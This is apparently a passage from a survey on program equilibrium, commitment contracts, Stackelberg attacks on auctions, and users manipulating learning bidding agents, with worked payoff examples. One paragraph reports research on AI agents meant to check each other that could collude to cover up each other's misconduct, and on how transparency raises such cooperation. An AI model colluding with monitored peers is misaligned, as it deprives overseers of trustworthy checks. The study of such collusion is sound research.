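In the Ethereum case, the brothers' validator sent a signature that the network rejected. A participant can also gain from altered software that sends only valid messages, if it changes what the others do. The proofs so far compare one participant's possible programs while holding everyone else's fixed. That comparison can mislead when participants see each other's programs before choosing their own, or when their programs learn from each other's behaviour.

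### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied players who each submit a program to a shared computer. Each program can read the others' text before choosing an action. Suppose two people are each deciding whether to open some of their disk space to the public. If both share, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one shares, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. In this prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so in a one-off game both refuse and each gets 1.

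Now suppose both submit a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. The texts match, so both share and get 3. If one of them submits any other program, the opposing program refuses, and the one who switched gets at most 1. The two programs form a program equilibrium, in which nobody gains by submitting a different one. Two programs that always refuse are also an equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), this text-matching program appeared in work from the 1980s.

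Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs such programs can sustain. Participant $i$'s threat point is the most it can get when the others try to hold its payoff down:

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

The players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each gets at least its threat point. If the texts match, each program plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player's text differs, the others' programs hold that player to the threat point. In the disk-space example the threat point is 1, so the programs could also sustain a deal in which one player always shares and the other shares half the time. The first would get 1.5 on average and the second 4.

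In a mechanism, this kind of cooperation can hurt the designer. In the second-price auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, all three bidders could submit a program that bids zero if the three texts match and 10 if they don't. They then tie at zero, and each wins a third of the time and pays nothing. Their average gains are about 3.3, 2.3 and 1.3, compared with 3, 0 and 0 under honest bidding, and the seller gets nothing instead of 7. A bidder who submits a different program faces two bids of 10, so it can't gain.

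The bidders must know that the program they read is the one that will run. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this, and remote attestation could do the same for separate machines. Technology that proves participants are running the specified program can therefore also help them prove to one another that they are running a collusive one.

Firms can make conditional commitments without software. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. If every shop does this, none can win customers by undercutting the others, and charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for each.

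### Cooperation without identical text

Exact matching is fragile because an extra space or a renamed variable makes two programs fail to match even if they behave identically. If two people wrote the disk-space program independently, their programs would almost certainly refuse each other.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that bases its choice on the other program's behaviour. It cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with a simulation in place of the previous round. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one program cooperates without simulating. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this takes ten program runs on average. A program that always refuses to cooperate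 would get 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

The method is harder to use in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that a program simulating two others starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new simulations on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each simulation starts another 1.8 on average, so the computation may never finish.

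A program can also be written to cooperate only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe such a program in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Earlier researchers had proved that two copies of it cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. Nobody can exploit the program, because the proof system proves only true statements.

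Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI agents that are meant to check one another but could cooperate by covering up each other's misconduct. They consider programs that have partial information about each other, such as which family of models the other belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency let the programs sustain more cooperation in equilibrium, and it also increased cooperation when successful programs replaced less successful ones. A designer who wants to prevent collusion might therefore limit what agents can find out about each other. The experiments used formal programs, so they are only indirect evidence about language models, which can't search for proofs about one another in the same way.

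### Contracts that make threats believable

In the disk-space game, the players submit their programs at the same time. A player who commits to a program first, and lets the others see it, can also use it to make a threat. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models this for players who can deploy smart contracts to act for them.

In this model, a game is a tree in which each branching point belongs to the player who moves there. A contract removes some of its owner's branches. It must leave at least one move at every point, and it can't treat two situations differently if its owner can't tell them apart. The other players see which branches are gone and respond to the smaller game.

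A player can benefit from removing some of their own options. In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's example, one player uses a contract to commit to an outcome that is disastrous for both players unless the other gives up 1 unit of payoff. The other player could ignore this threat if there were no contract, because carrying it out would ruin the player who made it, but the contract makes the disaster certain if they refuse.

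With one contract, the model gives the same result as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond. With two, the first contract can depend on the second, so the leader can punish a follower for making a commitment the leader doesn't want. Deploying first is never a disadvantage, because the leader can choose an empty contract that removes nothing.

Calculating in advance what contracts can do to a mechanism is difficult because the number of possible contracts grows exponentially with the size of the game. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method for two contracts when every player can see all earlier moves. When players have hidden information, finding the equilibrium is NP-complete with even one contract, so no known method is fast in every case. This makes it hard for designers to rule out every attack, and they remain exposed because some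 profitable attacks are simple.

### An auction in which the threat works

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) describe a simple attack of this kind in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*. Two identical items are for sale, and three bidders, with values of 10, 7 and 4, each want one. The two highest bidders win, and both pay the highest losing bid. If everyone bids honestly, the first two bidders win and pay 4 each.

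The bidder with a value of 10 now deploys a contract that bids two cents if both of the others commit to bidding one cent, and bids normally otherwise. If they agree, the leader gets an item for almost nothing and the other two draw lots for the second item. On average, the bidder with a value of 7 would then gain 3.5, compared with 3 in the honest auction, and the bidder with a value of 4 would gain 2 instead of nothing, so both agree.

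The bidder with a value of 4 can lead the attack too, but it needs a stronger threat, so it commits to bidding slightly more than 7 unless the others cooperate. If the bidder with a value of 7 refuses, it loses its item. If the bidder with a value of 10 refuses, it pays 7 and gains only 3, compared with 5 on average in the lottery. Carrying out the threat could leave the bidder with a value of 4 paying 7 for an item, so nobody would believe the threat without the contract.

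| | Gain of bidder with value 10 | Gain of bidder with value 7 | Gain of bidder with value 4 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest auction | 6 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Bidder with value 10 leads | 10 | 3.5 | 2 | About 0 |
| Bidder with value 4 leads | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | About 0 |

The attacks also give items to bidders who value them less. The winners' total value for the items falls from 17 in the honest auction to 15.5 on average in the first attack and 12.5 in the second.

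Every bid is valid and the seller computes the result correctly. The strategyproof inequality still holds, but it only compares outcomes in which the others' bids stay the same. By committing first, the leader changes those bids from 7 and 4 to one cent each.

The followers also have to bind themselves. Once the other two bids are one and two cents, the bidder with a value of 7 would rather bid 7 and be sure of getting an item for one cent. The leader's contract therefore has to check that the followers have deployed contracts that prevent this.

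### When the attack fails

In a larger auction with $n$ bidders and $m$ items, the leader can promise free items to some bidders and make the rest draw lots. Let $k$ be the number who are sure of an item, including the leader, and let $w$ be the highest value among those who would lose the honest auction. A bidder with value $v$ gains $v - w$ by refusing and $v(m-k)/(n-k)$ on average in the lottery, so it agrees if

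$$\frac{v}{w} < \frac{n-k}{n-m}.$$

In the auction above, $w$ is 4 and the right side is 2. The bidder with a value of 7 agrees because 7/4 is less than 2, but a bidder with a value of 10 would not. The attack therefore fails if the bidder with a value of 7 leads it, but succeeds if the bidder with a value of 4 leads it, because that bidder's threat raises $w$ to 7.

The attack works best when values are similar and there are nearly enough items for everyone. When values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, Landis and Schwartzbach show that it almost always works in large auctions with up to 53% more bidders than items. It also works in first-price auctions and under Ethereum's fee rule, where it removes most of the tips but not the base fee. If some bidders don't know about the attack, or value the item too highly to risk a lottery, the leader can let them have items for free.

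These theoretical results assume that bidders know one another's values and don't mind risk. The bidder with a value of 7 gives up a certain gain of 3 for an even chance of 7 or nothing, so a slightly cautious bidder would refuse. The model also gives each bidder a single transaction. If the follower could bind one account to a bid of one cent and bid 7 from another, its promise would not limit what it bids. Letting bidders create identities freely, which weakens many other mechanisms, could therefore protect this one.

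Landis and Schwartzbach suggest replacing the auction with a lottery when values are similar, since the attack produces one anyway. A reserve price would preserve some revenue and make the attack less attractive. With a reserve of $r$, the bidder with a value of 7 gains $(7-r)/2$ on average in the lottery and still gains 3 by refusing, so a reserve of 1 is enough to stop the first attack. Stopping the second takes a reserve of 4, because the leader then has nothing to gain. Bidders can also defend themselves by committing first, though this turns the auction into a race to commit. If the bidder with a value of 10 has already deployed a contract that bids 10 no matter what, threatening that bidder is pointless.

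### Users who mislead their own bidding agents

A participant can influence its rivals without announcing a commitment if the rivals' software learns from experience. Advertisers, for example, often enter what a click is worth to them and let an automated agent bid in thousands of auctions. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked whether users should report their true values to these agents.

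In their model, two agents bid repeatedly for the same kind of item. Each agent knows the value its user has declared and never bids more than that. After $T$ auctions, the agent's regret is the extra amount it could have earned with the best single fixed bid:

$$R_i^T = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b, b_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b_i^t, b_{-i}^t).$$

Here $b_i^t$ is the agent's bid in auction $t$ and $b_{-i}^t$ is its rival's. The agents are regret-minimising, meaning that their average regret, $R_i^T/T$, approaches zero. One regret-minimising method, multiplicative weights, starts by choosing among all possible bids at random, then gives more weight to those that would have done well.

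Low regret may not be all a user wants, because the regret formula, like the strategyproof inequality, takes the rival's bids as given. The rival's agent learned to make those bids by playing against the user's agent.

Kolumbus and Nisan simulated second-price auctions between agents with declared values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent soon learned to bid above 0.5 and won every auction after that. Every possible bid by the second agent then earned zero, so its learning no longer favored one bid over another. Its bids stayed spread between 0 and 0.5, with somewhat more weight on the higher ones. The winner paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

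A user whose true value is 0.4 can take advantage of this by exaggerating its value. Against a rival that has declared 0.5, the user always loses if it is truthful but always wins if it declares 1. It then pays about 0.27 on average, gaining about 0.13 per auction, and the item goes to the user who values it less. In simulations of 50,000 auctions, the user gained once it exaggerated enough, and gained more the further it exaggerated. With a higher declared value, its agent made fewer low bids at the start, so the rival's agent had fewer chances to learn that high bids can win.

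The user has changed only a setting, not any code, but this has the same effect as replacing the agent with one that bids more aggressively. It isn't clear which equilibrium the users would reach. Kolumbus and Nisan found many, with such different prices that they could not predict the seller's revenue.

### Why a first-price auction can do better

First-price auctions aren't strategyproof, but Kolumbus and Nisan found that users of learning agents should report their values to them truthfully. Suppose two users declare values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent overpays when it bids well above 0.5, so it learns to bid less. If it goes below 0.5, the second agent can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. Both bids end up near 0.5, and the first agent wins at about that price. If the first user's true value were only 0.4, they would lose about 0.1 each time.

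For the users, this is a second-price auction with declared values as the bids, so they do best by declaring their true values. The proof covers two agents that rarely choose bids that have done poorly in the past, and it assumes that their long-run pattern of bids stabilizes. The pattern did stabilize in the simulations, though very slowly when the two values were equal.

The advantage disappeared when Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, one of which got half as many clicks as the other. Both users had a true value of 1. In equilibrium, one user declares as high a value as possible and the other declares about 0.54. The auctioneer then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both are truthful, and the users keep the rest. Each user would prefer to be the one that exaggerates, but if both exaggerate, both lose money.

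These results also depend on how the agents learn and on the users' values. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in which all the agents first bid at random for long enough to learn that truthful bids are best in a second-price auction. In simulations with equal values, *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) found that multiplicative-weights agents did learn to bid truthfully in these auctions. This fits Kolumbus and Nisan's explanation, since neither agent could outbid the other's full value and shut it out early. Kolumbus and Nisan also expect smaller losses in real advertising auctions, which may have many bidders with changing values, but they say it is far from clear that the losses would be small.

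### Misreporting as a commitment

In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan show that the problem goes beyond auctions. Two firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce. If both tell their agents their true cost, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If one tells its agent that its cost is 3/8, that agent produces 1/4. The other firm's agent cuts its output to 1/8 in response, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32, or about 0.031.

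The false cost works like a contract to produce more than the firm otherwise would. The rival's agent doesn't need to see this commitment because it learns about it from the market. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in a broad class of games, even a user with a dominant strategy can gain by misreporting if it would benefit from committing first in a Stackelberg game, provided its agent accepts a wide enough range of settings. But the firms don't benefit if both misreport. They settle on a declared cost of 2/5, and each earns only 1/50.

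Better learning algorithms can make agents harder to manipulate. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reviews research showing that a seller can extract a buyer's entire gain if the buyer's agent relies on the average past performance of each action. In ordinary games, agents resist manipulation if they have low swap regret, meaning they could not have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) adapts standard algorithms to auctions in which a bidder's value changes each time. The agent learns a rule that sets a bid for each value and never lowers the bid as the value rises.

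But low swap regret doesn't solve the problem in the second-price auction above. The losing agent would earn zero with any permitted bid, so it has no regret of either kind. Its low bids hurt only the seller. The designer could supply agents that bid the declared value, but users could replace them.

Owners can also change how their agents learn. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) studies sellers who choose the learning settings of their own pricing agents, including how quickly they learn and how often they experiment. The equilibrium settings depended on whether the sellers cared about profits made during learning. If only the final prices counted, the agents experimented 44% of the time, because the sellers did not care about profits lost to mistakes during learning.

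*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) describes a method that designers could use to look for such problems in advance. The designer samples the learning strategies that owners might choose, simulates every pair in repeated pricing or auctions, and puts the average payoffs in a table. The designer can then treat the table as a game between the owners and check whether any owner gains by switching strategies. The method can find a profitable strategy only if the sample includes it, so an owner who writes a new learning algorithm may still gain.
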